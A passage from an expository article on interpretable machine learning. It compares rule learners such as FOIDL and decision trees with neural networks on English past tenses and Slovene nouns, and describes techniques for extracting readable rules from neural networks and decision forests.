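Direct learning was also slow. With 500 verbs, FOIDL took an average of 1,071 minutes, or nearly 18 hours, while FOIL took 48 minutes. FOIL ran on a computer about twice as fast, so on equal hardware FOIDL would have been roughly 11 times slower. FOIDL spent most of its time rerunning the unfinished clause on the examples for every literal it considered. Ling gave no times for SPA, but Mooney and Califf assumed it was fairly quick because it is based on C4.5. A forest might therefore be the only practical choice for someone with many thousands of examples.

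FOIDL also relied on knowledge that people supplied. Mooney and Califf gave it the definition of `split` and declared that it divides a word into a prefix and a suffix, which the program may not split further. They also gave it a list of prefixes and suffixes to test for, made up of all those that occur in at least two training words. A program can compile such a list automatically, but people had decided that beginnings and endings were what mattered.

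This decision suits English. Even *sing* and *sang* fit if one treats *ing* and *ang* as the endings. The decision would suit Arabic much less, because many Arabic words change the vowels between their consonants. Ling's conversion relied on the same decision. Mooney and Califf claimed only that their method needed significantly less of this kind of preparation than earlier work, which seems fair, since SPA needed a layout of slots and a special default for copying sounds.

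On the evidence of 1995, FOIDL was the better choice for someone starting with a list of verbs and wanting readable rules, because it had produced such rules and they had been tested. It would not help someone who already has a forest and wants to know how it works. FOIDL's rules would describe the verbs, and could disagree with the forest on any new word. They would not explain, for instance, why SPA turned *goav* into *wov*.

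### Slovene nouns

Mooney and Califf admitted that the past tense was their only convincing test, and that other problems were needed to show that ordered first-order rules were useful in general. Džeroski and Erjavec soon tried FOIDL on Slovene, which has a much richer grammar than English. In *Learning Slovene Declensions with FOIDL* (1997), they had it learn the genitive singular of nouns, as in *miza* ("table") and *mize* ("of the table"). They treated each gender as a separate task and supplied the same `split` definition, but no other knowledge of Slovene.

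To judge the difficulty, they first counted how many rules of the form "remove this ending and add that one" it takes to cover all the nouns:

| Gender | Nouns | Ending rules needed | Training nouns | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 2,755 | 10 | About 460 | 99.1% |
| Neuter | 1,323 | 11 | 441 | 95.9% |
| Masculine | 2,893 | 24 | About 480 | 86.4% |

With the training sets halved, accuracy averaged 99.3%, 94.4% and 85.0% over five runs, so the second half of the data had added little.

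The rules were less tidy than the English ones. For feminine nouns, FOIDL found the three most common patterns, but one clause tested whether the noun ended in *v* and then whether it ended in *ev*, so the first test was redundant. For neuter nouns, it produced 18 clauses and five memorized exceptions. Only four of the clauses matched other patterns that Džeroski and Erjavec had identified. The remaining 14 were attempts at a single rule, which replaces a final *e* with *a* and accounts for 969 of the 1,323 nouns. Those 14 clauses look much like FOIL's collection of clauses for "add *ed*".

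The clause at the bottom, where a reader would expect the general rule, adds *sa*, a pattern that fits only two nouns in the set. The gain formula may be responsible. A clause that adds something to the whole word scores well at the first step, as with the six English verbs. To replace a final vowel, FOIDL must first split the word, which brings no gain by itself. This preference for additions helps with English verbs, whose regular ending is an addition, but the common neuter patterns in Slovene are replacements.

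Džeroski and Erjavec could read the masculine rules and judge the 30 nouns that FOIDL had memorized. Some needed memorizing because nothing in their basic form reveals the genitive. Others followed regular patterns that FOIDL's general rules also covered. One group of rules was a long list of word endings after which an *e* disappears. The *e* disappears in *triangel* (genitive *triangla*) but stays in *angel* (*angela*), because the vowel is pronounced differently in the two words, which Slovene spelling does not show.

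From this, Džeroski and Erjavec concluded that FOIDL made errors because it lacked information about the nouns, including their pronunciation, whether they refer to living things, and whether they are of foreign origin. They could not have learned this from the 86.4% accuracy alone. However, their diagnosis depended on a good knowledge of Slovene, and they reordered the masculine rules into natural groups before presenting them. They also wanted a further program to remove the irrelevant conditions.

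Some masculine nouns ending in *a* have two correct genitives. Erjavec noted that FOIDL cannot learn these nouns because it allows only one correct answer for each word.

FOIDL was also too slow to train on more than about 500 examples. In *Learning Multilingual Morphology with CLOG*, Manandhar, Džeroski and Erjavec (1998) used CLOG, a new program that also learns ordered first-order rules but can handle much larger training sets. They tested both systems on word endings in English, Romanian, Czech, Slovene and Estonian. The two were about equally accurate with the same training data, and CLOG did significantly better with more data.

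## Whether readable models were less accurate

On the verbs, readable programs lost little or no accuracy. With 500 training verbs, the best versions of the rules, the trees and the networks all got about 83% of new verbs right, and FOIDL passed that score with only 100. But the research groups used different verb formats and test samples, and the format often affected accuracy more than the kind of model did.

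### Scores on one list of verbs

All these systems learned from MacWhinney's list in phonetic spelling, with regular and irregular verbs mixed. The last three columns give the percentage of new verbs they got right:

| System | Training verbs | Format of the verbs | Test verbs | Regular | Irregular | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling's network | 500 | Slots, phonetic features | 500, three runs | 61.7 | 13.1 | 56.6 |
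| Ling's network | 500 | Slots, one unit per phoneme | 500, three runs | 60.3 | 15.0 | 55.6 |
| SPA | 500 | Slots, phonetic features | 500, three runs | 59.4 | 11.7 | 54.4 |
| SPA | 500 | Slots, phoneme symbols | 500, three runs | 82.4 | 23.9 | 76.3 |
| SPA | 500 | Right-aligned slots, ending kept apart | 500, three runs | – | – | 82.8 |
| Bullinaria's network | 500 | Sliding window | 500, three runs | 89.5 | 16.2 | 82.9 |
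| FOIL | 500 | Stem, ending to remove, ending to add | Unseen verbs | – | – | 83.3 |
| FOIDL | 100 | Lists of phonemes | 500, ten runs | – | – | Above 82.8 |

Small differences in the last column are not meaningful, since half a percentage point is only two or three verbs in a test of 500. When Ling repeated the fourth row in 1998 with ten random samples instead of three, SPA averaged 74.3% instead of 76.3%. Scores of 82.8%, 82.9% and 83.3% are therefore practically the same, but the 20-point gap between SPA and Ling's network is far too large to be an accident of sampling.

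Mooney and Califf's learning curve for FOIDL passes SPA's best score at 100 training verbs. They also ran FOIL themselves, and FOIDL's lead over it was statistically significant. IFOIL, their version without ordered clauses, barely beat Ling's network because it overfitted the training verbs. Its individual clauses are as easy to read as FOIDL's, so readability does not guarantee accuracy either.

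Every score in the table is lower than a program would get by giving every verb its regular ending. Of the 1,389 verbs that Bullinaria used, 1,253 are regular, so this rule would be right 90% of the time.

The programs fell short largely because training on irregular verbs caused errors on regular ones. Bullinaria's network got 92% of new regular verbs right after training on 1,000 regular and irregular verbs, and all of them right after training on 1,000 regular verbs. Its mistakes after the mixed training included a past tense of *snow* that rhymes with *grew*, and *fred* for *freed*. SPA had the same problem. FOIDL memorizes verbs that fit none of its rules instead of generalizing from them, which probably helped it avoid some of these errors.

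### Learning from regular verbs alone

Ling also trained his programs on regular verbs only, and Bullinaria and Mooney and Califf repeated the exercise. Here a program only has to copy the stem and choose among three endings. The table gives the percentage of new regular verbs each system got right:

| Training verbs | Ling's network | Ling's network with copying connections | SPA, 1994 | Bullinaria's network | SPA with a sliding window, 1998 |
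|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 55.4 | 51.3 | 88.7 |
| 100 | 24.9 | 34.6 | 72.9 | 83.6 | 95.3 |
| 300 | 58.2 | 59.8 | 87.0 | 98.5 | – |
| 500 | 67.9 | 82.6 | 92.5 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| 1,000 | 87.3 | 92.0 | 93.5 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

Bullinaria's network looks clearly better from 100 verbs upwards only if the last column is left out. That column gives SPA's results after Ling added a sliding window to it as well. Bullinaria remarked that no symbolic program could do better than 100%. With 1,000 training verbs, only about 250 regular verbs remain for testing, so 99.7% means less than one error per test on average.

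Bullinaria attributed his network's improvement over Ling's mainly to the sliding window, which lets the network learn from every position at once. The average stem has 4.95 phonemes, so his network should need only about a fifth as many verbs as the older one to do equally well. The scores in the table roughly fit this prediction. The older network with copying connections scored 82.6% after 500 verbs, and his scored 83.6% after 100. He estimated that the older design would need at least 3,000 regular verbs to reach perfect accuracy.

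If this is right, the older network's main problem was the slots. Ling's decision forest had the same problem and also improved greatly when he removed them.

With 50 verbs, however, SPA with the window scored 88.7%, against 51.3% for the network with the window. A small sample may not contain the rarest phonemes, and Bullinaria's network could not learn weights for a phoneme missing from its training sample, so it could not copy that phoneme. Its alignment errors in small samples probably lowered its score too.

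### Format and model type changed together

The first four rows of the table of mixed verbs come closest to separating the effect of the format from that of the learning method. Given the same phonetic features, the network and SPA were about equal. Plain phoneme symbols helped SPA a great deal but did not help the network. Neither decision trees nor the symbols can therefore be credited with the whole gap between 56.6% and 76.3%, since the trees needed the symbols to gain their advantage.

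Ling suggested that using phoneme features made the trees less accurate because each tree can output only yes or no. SPA grows a separate tree for each of a phoneme's ten features, so a single wrong output can turn one phoneme into another or leave a tie, which SPA breaks at random. A network's outputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the program picks the phoneme closest to all ten together, so an uncertain output is less likely to cause an error.

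He then tried codes designed to survive such mistakes. In an error-correcting code, each phoneme is a long string of ones and zeros that differs from every other phoneme's string in many places. With a difference of at least 20 places, for example, up to nine bits can be wrong and the nearest string is still the right phoneme. For this test he kept only words of up to eight phonemes:

| Format | Ling's network | SPA |
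|---|---|---|
| 23-bit code | 65.6 | 72.4 |
| 46-bit code | 67.4 | 77.2 |
| Phoneme symbols | – | 78.3 |

These codes contain no phonetic information, yet SPA did nearly as well with them as with symbols. That supports Ling's explanation that the features failed because they were fragile. The gap between the two models also shrank to about ten points.

However, the error-correcting codes make the trees useless to a reader. A person can follow each step of a tree that predicts the seventeenth bit of an arbitrary 46-bit code, but would learn nothing about English from it. SPA got its best score in this test with the format that a person can read. This result favours readable models but may be particular to this task.

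The sliding window gives the fairest comparison of a tree and a network, because both then receive the verbs in much the same way:

| Training verbs, mixed | Bullinaria's network | SPA with a sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.9 | 81.4 |
| 1,000 | 84.1 | 81.6 |

Here the network is ahead by 1.5 and 2.5 points. Some of that may be chance, since Bullinaria averaged three runs and Ling ten, on different samples. Bullinaria also warned that his results were not directly comparable with Ling's, because Ling had dropped the verbs that did not fit his slots. On this evidence, the single readable tree got at most two or three more verbs in a hundred wrong than the network did.

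Choosing FOIDL would have meant giving up less accuracy. Ling told Mooney and Califf about his results with a sliding window, and they reported that these were significantly better than ordinary SPA's but still below FOIDL's.

### Ling's rules for a fair comparison

By 1998 the groups had been announcing improvements over each other for several years, and Ling proposed rules for comparing two models. Both would learn from the same random samples of verbs in the same format, but each could use the settings that suited it best, since a network may need a different internal code from a tree. Ling also wanted researchers to repeat each test on several samples and report scores for small training sets as well as large ones, because any powerful model will do well with enough examples. In the tests on regular verbs, for instance, SPA led the network with copying connections by 41 points after 50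 verbs and by 1.5 points after 1,000.

His most useful rule was to compare models with matching structure, since otherwise one may win only because the other lacks an equivalent feature. SPA without its copying default should be tested against an ordinary network, SPA with the default against a network with copying connections, and SPA with a sliding window against a network with a window or recurrent connections.

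MacWhinney's network of 1993 shows how much the format can flatter a model. It scored 80.0% after training on 1,200 verbs, much better than any earlier slot-based network. Ling found that MacWhinney had switched to the right-aligned format in which the regular ending has slots of its own. In that format SPA averaged 89.0%. The test had only 102 verbs, so the difference comes to nine verbs, and MacWhinney ran the network once. (The separate scores that Ling quotes, 91% of 87 regular verbs and 27% of 15 irregular ones, actually work out at about 81%.)

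Ling carried out only part of his own programme. He reran SPA in nine combinations of format and structure but built no new networks, saying that network experts should do that. He compared SPA with his own 1994 network, which had scored 56.6%; SPA without the copying default now scored 72.4%. He did not mention Bullinaria's network, which most closely matched his sliding window.

He also conceded that it seemed "quite possible" that someone could always build a better model of either kind. This weakens any claim that trees or networks are more accurate in general, because one program's score doesn't limit what other programs of that kind can achieve.

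A weaker claim is enough to justify using a readable model, namely that one exists whose accuracy is close to the best available. This was true for English verbs in 1995, but it could stop being true as networks improved, and they later improved a great deal.

### The rule learner and the encoder-decoder

In 2018, Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell tested a modern network on 4,039 English verbs, of which 168 were irregular. They described the work in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*. Their network was an encoder-decoder, and for comparison they used the rule learner of Albright and Hayes. Both trained on 80% of the verbs, and these are their scores on the 10% set aside for testing:

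| Model | Regular | Irregular | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder network | 98.9 | 28.6 | 95.1 |
| Albright and Hayes's rules | 100.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |

The overall difference was two or three verbs out of about 400, which was not statistically significant. The rules got every regular verb right and every irregular verb wrong, because the regular form always scored highest. They failed even on irregular verbs in the training data, where the network got 97.6% right. A list of known irregular verbs would easily fix that failure, and FOIDL makes such a list itself.

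New irregular verbs have no such simple remedy, but the network's success with them is less impressive than it looks. Three of the five correct answers that Kirov and Cotterell list are for *retell*, *partake* and *withdraw*, which contain shorter verbs that were in the training data. A rule learner that recognised prefixes could have got those three. The other two are *slung*, by analogy with *flung* and *clung*, and *forsook*.

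The rule learner had more help, since it was given a feature system and a list of impossible sound sequences, while the network had to work out from the verbs which phonemes behave alike. This may make the comparison unfair as a test of how people learn, but an engineer who has the list might as well use it.

### Invented verbs and random seeds

An invented verb such as *scride* has no correct past tense, so the only standard is what people say. In *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, Albright and Hayes (2003) asked people to produce past tenses for invented verbs and, in a second experiment, also to rate several possible forms. They argued that speakers use many rules of different strengths, for regular as well as irregular verbs. Kirov and Cotterell found that their network's probabilities matched the forms people produced better than the rules' scores did. The correlations for regular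 forms were 0.48 for the network and 0.35 for the rules, and for irregular forms they were 0.45 and 0.36.

In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained the same kind of network 20 times, varying only the random starting weights and which of two versions of the verb list it learned from. All 20 came close to the best possible accuracy on real verbs, but their correlations with people's regular forms ranged from 0.15 to 0.56, and with irregular forms from 0.23 to 0.41. Kirov and Cotterell had reported a single network, which was near the top of the range.

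Perhaps each network should count as one speaker, since people differ too. Corkery and colleagues therefore trained 50 networks and pooled their answers. They compared the pool, the average of ten single networks and the rules with both of Albright and Hayes's experiments, using two kinds of correlation. One looks only at the ranking of the forms, and the other at the actual values:

| People's responses | Correlation of | Forms | Rules | Single networks, average | 50 networks pooled |
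|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | Rankings | Regular | 0.35 | 0.32 | **0.45** |
| Produced | Rankings | Irregular | **0.36** | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Produced | Values | Regular | **0.62** | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Produced | Values | Irregular | 0.14 | 0.16 | **0.17** |
| Rated | Rankings | Regular | **0.55** | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Rated | Rankings | Irregular | **0.57** | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Rated | Values | Regular | **0.71** | 0.34 | 0.40 |
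| Rated | Values | Irregular | **0.48** | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The rules, by then more than fifteen years old, matched people's preferences best on six of the eight measures. The networks were at some disadvantage because they had learned to give one correct answer per verb and usually put more than 98% of the probability on a single form, while people's preferences are more mixed. Networks whose training was stopped early spread the probability more evenly and matched people better, but they got only 6.5% of the real irregular verbs right.

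The pooled networks also produced irregular forms too often. People slightly preferred to leave the invented verb *chind* unchanged, but the networks' top answer was *chound*. People favoured the regular form for every other verb, while the networks' top answer was irregular for several of them.

The instability matters to anyone choosing between models. Twenty networks with practically the same accuracy on real verbs disagreed about the alternatives for new verbs, though nearly all of them agreed on the first choice, which was usually regular. Their accuracy scores did not show this difference. Albright and Hayes's method has no random starting weights, so it always learns the same rules from the same verbs.

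### Verb models since 2020

Rule learners have continued to develop. *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021) introduces ATP, a program that relies on the linguist Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle. According to the principle, a rule that could apply to $N$ words is worth keeping only if the number of exceptions $e$ is small enough:

$$e \le \frac{N}{\ln N}$$

For 1,389 verbs the limit is 192 exceptions. Bullinaria's list had 136 irregular verbs, so a learner can keep the regular rule and memorize the irregular verbs. If there are too many exceptions, ATP divides the words into groups and looks for a narrower rule in each, dividing the groups again if necessary. This suits German plurals, which have several competing endings and no rule as dominant as the English *-ed*.

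Most work in the past two years has compared networks with people rather than with readable rules. *Some innate characteristics of neural network models of morphological inflection* (2025) notes that networks have become far more accurate, but finds that they still have several of their predecessors' faults when compared with children. The networks generalize poorly when they have seen few forms of each word, apply irregular patterns too freely, and do not improve in the order that children do.

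The 1986 network already had the second fault. Children often say *goed* but hardly ever treat a regular verb as irregular. In *Re-evaluating the Evaluation of Neural Morphological Inflection Models*, Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues sorted the errors that several newer networks made on the English past tense and other tasks. One network made more errors like *goed* than wrongly irregular forms, but by a much smaller margin than children do. Most errors from a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, were either unnatural or wrongly irregular forms.

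Spanish provides a similar case. In verbs like *poner* ("to put"), an unusual stem appears in *pongo* ("I put") and throughout the present subjunctive, as in *ponga* and *pongas*. Neither sound nor meaning explains why these forms share a stem. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) reports that transformers extended the pattern to invented verbs more readily than Spanish speakers did. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compared other transformers with 107 native speakers, who had each received two forms of an invented verb and supplied a third. The transformers learned the pattern in real verbs, but none matched the speakers on invented ones.

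The networks may still be accurate on real words, and a person who wants correct Spanish may not care that a model is more consistent than the speakers. But overall accuracy can hide errors that do matter. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) examined two kinds of network on the Japanese past tense and traced 30–43% of the remaining errors to one type of irregular verb that made up less than 1% of the data. Removing only that type from the data improved generalization more than removing all irregular verbs.

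*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested large language models on the plurals of 30 invented words in each of several languages. The number of speakers predicted the models' accuracy better than the complexity of the grammar did, presumably because larger communities write more text to learn from. FOIDL, by contrast, needed only 100 verbs, so a readable program could still be a sensible choice for a language with few written records, though the study did not test such a program.

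Researchers still disagree about how to compare models. In *Evaluating learning trajectories of neural morphology acquisition models*, Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) blame much of the confusion about networks on inconsistent training and evaluation. Ling made the same complaint in 1998.

### Accuracy and readability beyond verbs

The verbs were an easy case for readable models because English forms most past tenses by a short rule. In 1991 Jude Shavlik, Raymond Mooney (later of FOIDL) and Geoffrey Towell compared decision trees and neural networks on other problems. Ling cited their study and three others as evidence that ID3's accuracy came within about five percentage points of that of networks on many real tasks. In those tasks, the program chose one category, such as a diagnosis, rather than building a word.

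Whether a five-point loss of accuracy matters depends on the use. A bank might accept five more errors per hundred cases in exchange for rules its staff can check, while a hospital might not. The five points are also an average, and the gap varied widely between tasks, which Ling explained with geometry. If each example is a point in space with one axis per attribute, each test in a decision tree cuts the space at a right angle to an axis. Suppose a loan is safe whenever income exceeds debt, so that the boundary is a diagonal line. A tree that can only test income and debt separately has to approximate that line with a staircase of many tests, but a single unit in a network can represent it directly. When the examples fall into many separate boxes, the tree has the advantage and the network may need many units.

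However, "income exceeds debt" is readable. The tree does badly because its questions cannot express it, and adding the difference between income and debt as an attribute would solve the problem. FOIL had similar trouble with "does not end in *e*". Much of the accuracy that readable models seem to lose is lost in this way, and people can recover some of it if they know what to add.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known modern case against the trade-off in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that when the data consist of meaningful attributes, such as age or blood pressure, complicated and simple models often perform about equally well. Many models usually fit such data almost equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is simple. She added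 that people who can read a model notice and fix problems in the data, which can make the final model more accurate.

One of her examples is a decision list that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula that American courts use, but both were right only about two-thirds of the time. The records may have contained too little information for any model to do better, in which case using a simple model would not reduce accuracy. The result does not show that simple models do as well when the data are more informative. Finding the best short list can also take far more computation than training an opaque model.

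Rudin's argument applies most naturally to data in tables, with one row per case and one column per attribute. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022), Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared neural networks with tree-based models on 45 data sets and found the tree-based models more accurate. These were voting forests and boosted trees, which combine the results of hundreds of small trees and so are hard to read. In 2025 Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, was more accurate than boosted trees on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. The most accurate models for tables are therefore opaque too, but Rudin argues that their lead is often too small to justify using them.

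Neural networks are much more accurate than readable models on images and language. The attributes of a photograph are the brightness and colour of its pixels, and a single pixel means nothing on its own. People can read a rule such as "if pixel 4,012 is dark", but it doesn't help them understand the decision, and the same is true of a tree for the seventeenth bit of a phoneme. Networks build their own attributes from the pixels, and nobody has written or learned a short set of rules that recognises everyday objects as well as networks do.

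Word endings are an intermediate case. The phonemes are meaningful and the patterns are often short enough to write down, but Kirov and Cotterell note that even the most successful rule systems often trailed networks by more than ten percentage points on inflection tasks in 2016. On the English past tense, the two were nearly level.

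## Extracting rules from voting forests and neural networks

When the most accurate model is opaque, choosing a readable one instead may reduce accuracy. A possible solution is to train the most accurate model available and then extract readable rules from it, as Ling proposed to do with his decision forest.

Extracted rules that replace the original model must be accurate, but they need not follow the model closely. Fidelity matters when the model stays in use and the rules only explain it, because the rules will mislead readers wherever the model gives a different answer.

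### Querying a network with TREPAN

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, a program that learns a decision tree from a network's outputs. It doesn't use the network's weights, so it works with any model that produces an output for a given input. Bullinaria had probed his network with single phonemes by hand, and TREPAN does something similar automatically, on a much larger scale.

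TREPAN first replaces the correct answer for each training example with the network's answer. It then grows a tree much as C4.5 does, but it can also make up new examples and run the network on them. Because the training examples are split at each test, C4.5 often has to choose the lowest tests in a tree using very few of them. TREPAN avoids this by making up enough new examples to consider at least 1,000 before choosing any test.

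TREPAN creates an artificial example by drawing a random value for each attribute, following the frequencies in the training data and the constraints set by tests higher up in the tree. It draws each value separately, so it may combine values that never occur together in real cases. Some of the tree's tests are then used to classify cases that will never arise.

TREPAN also chooses carefully where to extend the tree. It gives each unfinished node $n$ the score

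$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the share of examples that arrive at the node and fidelity is how often the node's current answer matches the network's. Suppose 30% of examples reach one node, where the tree matches the network 90% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it matches 60% of the time. The scores are 0.03 and 0.04, so TREPAN extends the less visited node. If someone stops the program early, the tree already covers the most important disagreements.

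The tests can have the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions are true". For example, "at least two of fever, cough and headache" is a single test, while an ordinary rule set needs three rules for it, one for each pair of symptoms. To build such a test, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time.

Craven and Shavlik tried the method on four problems and allowed at most 15 tests per tree. The problems were diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and telling the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. All figures except the number of tests are percentages:

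| Problem | Accuracy of C4.5 | Accuracy of TREPAN | Accuracy of network | TREPAN's fidelity | Tests in C4.5's tree | Tests in TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 71.0 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 94.1 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 84.4 | 87.6 | 90.6 | 85.7 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 90.3 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 89.2 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 95.9 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

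The extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four problems, though the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They kept 80% of the network's advantage over C4.5 for heart disease, about half for promoters and voting, and 29% for protein coding. The "at least *m* of *n*" tests don't explain the improvement, because a program that used such tests but learned directly from the data did worse than TREPAN on every problem.

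Craven and Shavlik argued that TREPAN's trees were as comprehensible as ordinary ones, but they measured only size. A test with several conditions takes longer to read than a test with one. TREPAN's trees had slightly more conditions in total than C4.5's for heart disease and voting, and about twice as many for promoters. For protein coding they had far fewer, 36 against 155.

The promoter results also show that two models with similar accuracy can disagree on many cases. The tree was only three points less accurate than the network, but the two gave different answers on 14.3% of the test cases. Since there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them was right each time they disagreed. The accuracy scores imply that the network was right and the tree wrong in about 8.7% of all cases, and the reverse in about 5.7%. The tree is quite a good replacement for the network, but as an explanation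 of the network it would be wrong about one answer in seven.

TREPAN's evidence about the network always comes from samples. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* instead uses validity interval analysis, which calculates the ranges of values a network's units can take when the inputs lie within given ranges. This can prove that a rule holds for every input it covers. But according to Craven and Shavlik, Thrun had no way of searching for a short set of such rules.

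### Why reading every tree does not help

A voting forest, unlike a network, already consists of readable trees, but this helps little in extracting rules because the trees are so numerous and large. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) predicted household income from a survey of 4,000 Americans. A single small tree, which they could write out as four sentences, had an R² of 0.28 on new respondents, meaning that it accounted for 28% of the variation in income. A set of 500 boosted trees reached 0.55. Each of these trees had six levels of tests and up to 64 leaves, so explaining them all in the same way would take up to 32,000 sentences.

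Even a person who read all 32,000 would not know the answer for a given household without adding up the contributions of 500 trees. The difficulty already appears with three. Suppose that a bank decides on loans by the majority vote of these trees, with income and debt in thousands of dollars:

| Tree | Approves the loan if |
|---|---|
| A | Income is above 30 |
| B | Debt is at most 10 |
| C | Income is above 50 and debt is at most 20 |

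The bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, because trees B and C vote against it. Someone who had read only tree A would expect the bank to lend.

To find out what the bank does, one can divide the applicants at every threshold in the trees and count the votes for approval:

| | Debt up to 10 | Debt from 10 to 20 | Debt above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up to 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
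| Income from 30 to 50 | **2** | 1 | 1 |
| Income above 50 | **3** | **2** | 1 |

The bank approves the three cells in bold. One can also get there by logic. Approval takes at least two trees, and there are three possible pairs. A and B agree if income is above 30 and debt at most 10. A and C agree if income is above 50 and debt at most 20. B and C agree if income is above 50 and debt at most 10, but A and B already cover those applicants. This leaves two rules:

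- *If income is above 30 and debt is at most 10, approve the loan.*
- *If income is above 50 and debt is at most 20, approve the loan.*

The bank refuses everyone else. The rules give the forest's answer for every possible applicant, so the bank could use the rules instead of the trees, as supporters of conversion hope.

### How exact rules grow

The loan rules are short because the trees test the same two attributes and one pair of trees turned out to be redundant. Suppose instead that eleven trees each test a different symptom, and the forest diagnoses a disease if at least six of them vote for it. Every choice of six symptoms gives a separate rule, and none of them covers another, so there are 462 rules with six conditions each. With 101 such trees deciding by majority, there would be about 2 × 10²⁹ rules.

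The same condition can be written in one line as "at least six of these eleven symptoms", a form that TREPAN's tests allow but ordinary if-then rules do not. As with "income exceeds debt", the length depends partly on what the rule language allows. But real forests have trees of many shapes, and there may be no short way to state their majority vote.

Pagliarini, Paradiso and colleagues, in *Minimal Rules from Decision Forests* (2024), state the problem in general terms. For each class, they take every combination of paths that could lead more than half the trees to vote for it, and join the combinations with "or". The resulting rule is exact but usually very redundant. They then look for the shortest rule that gives the forest's answer on all the available data, and note that even this rule may be exponentially long in the size of the forest.

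They also consider rules that are reliable but incomplete. The second loan rule is an example, since the bank approves everyone the rule covers, but also some people it doesn't. Such a rule can be much shorter. It can explain exactly why the bank approved a particular applicant's loan, but it leaves the rest of the forest unexplained.

One can also combine the trees into a single tree. *Why Does Bagging Work?* (Domingos, 1997) describes the simplest way, which is to attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. In the loan example this gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 leaves, although a tree with five leaves is enough. With 100 trees of ten leaves each, it would give 10¹⁰⁰ leaves.

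*Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) describes an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer that finds the smallest single tree with exactly the same predictions as a random forest. Even this tree can be far too large to read.

The alternative is to accept some errors. Suppose the bank keeps only the first loan rule, and 8% of applicants have an income above 50 and a debt between 10 and 20. The shortened description then has a fidelity of 92%, but all its errors fall on that 8%. An employee who relied on the rule would wrongly tell all of these applicants that the bank would refuse them a loan.

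### Domingos's artificial examples

Domingos applied an approximation similar to TREPAN's to bagging. He generated many random examples, labelled each with the ensemble's answer, and ran the original learning program, C4.5RULES, on them. C4.5RULES turns decision trees into propositional rules, so the result was a single rule set. Domingos (1998) called the method CMM and added the original training examples to the artificial ones.

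He tested it on 26 data sets. Bagging was more accurate than a single rule set on 22 of them, and on 18 of those the extracted rules were also more accurate than the single rule set. On average, the extracted rules kept 60% of bagging's gain in accuracy. For example, if a single rule set had an error rate of 20% and the ensemble 15%, one would expect the extracted rules to have an error rate of about 17%.

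The extracted rules were always more complex than those learned directly, usually by a factor of two to six, counting all conditions and conclusions. A rule set with 30 conditions and conclusions would grow to between 60 and 180. That is still much smaller than an ensemble of 25 rule sets, but a specialist who would check one page of rules might not read several.

A cleverer method may not avoid this growth. Domingos investigated why bagging works, and his evidence suggests that it partly makes up for the learning program's excessive preference for simple models. When he varied the amount of pruning and the number of artificial examples, accuracy tended to rise with complexity, so the extra rules probably contributed to the improvement. A person therefore has to choose how much accuracy to trade for brevity.

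The 60% figure is about accuracy, not how often the rules agreed with the ensemble. This doesn't matter if the rules replace the ensemble, as Domingos intended, because they are then a transparent model that learned from an opaque one.

*A Rule Extraction Technique Applied to Ensembles of Neural Networks, Random Forests* (2021) turns every path in a forest into a small neural network, joins these into one large network, and grows a single tree from the training examples, using the network's answers as labels. It then removes as many rules and conditions as possible, leaving rules that approximate the forest. Besides fidelity, the experiments measured how accurate the rules were when they agreed with the original model. For anyone who uses extracted rules as explanations, it therefore seems a sensible precaution to run both the rules and the original model and withhold the explanation whenever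 they disagree.

### First-order forests without artificial examples

Making up examples is easy when every example is a row with the same attributes, but much harder in inductive logic programming, where an example may be a molecule with any number of atoms and bonds. Atoms and bonds chosen at random would rarely form a possible molecule. An earlier method by Van Assche and others built such examples piece by piece, but users had to supply extra definitions so the program could check whether the pieces were consistent.

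Van Assche and Blockeel, in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2007), found a way to do without artificial examples. Their program grows one first-order tree and takes its candidate tests from the trees in the ensemble. To choose among the tests, it needs to know how likely the ensemble is to predict each class $C$ when some conditions $A$ hold. For one tree in the ensemble, it estimates this as

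$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_j P(C \mid \text{leaf}_j)\,P(\text{leaf}_j \mid A)$$

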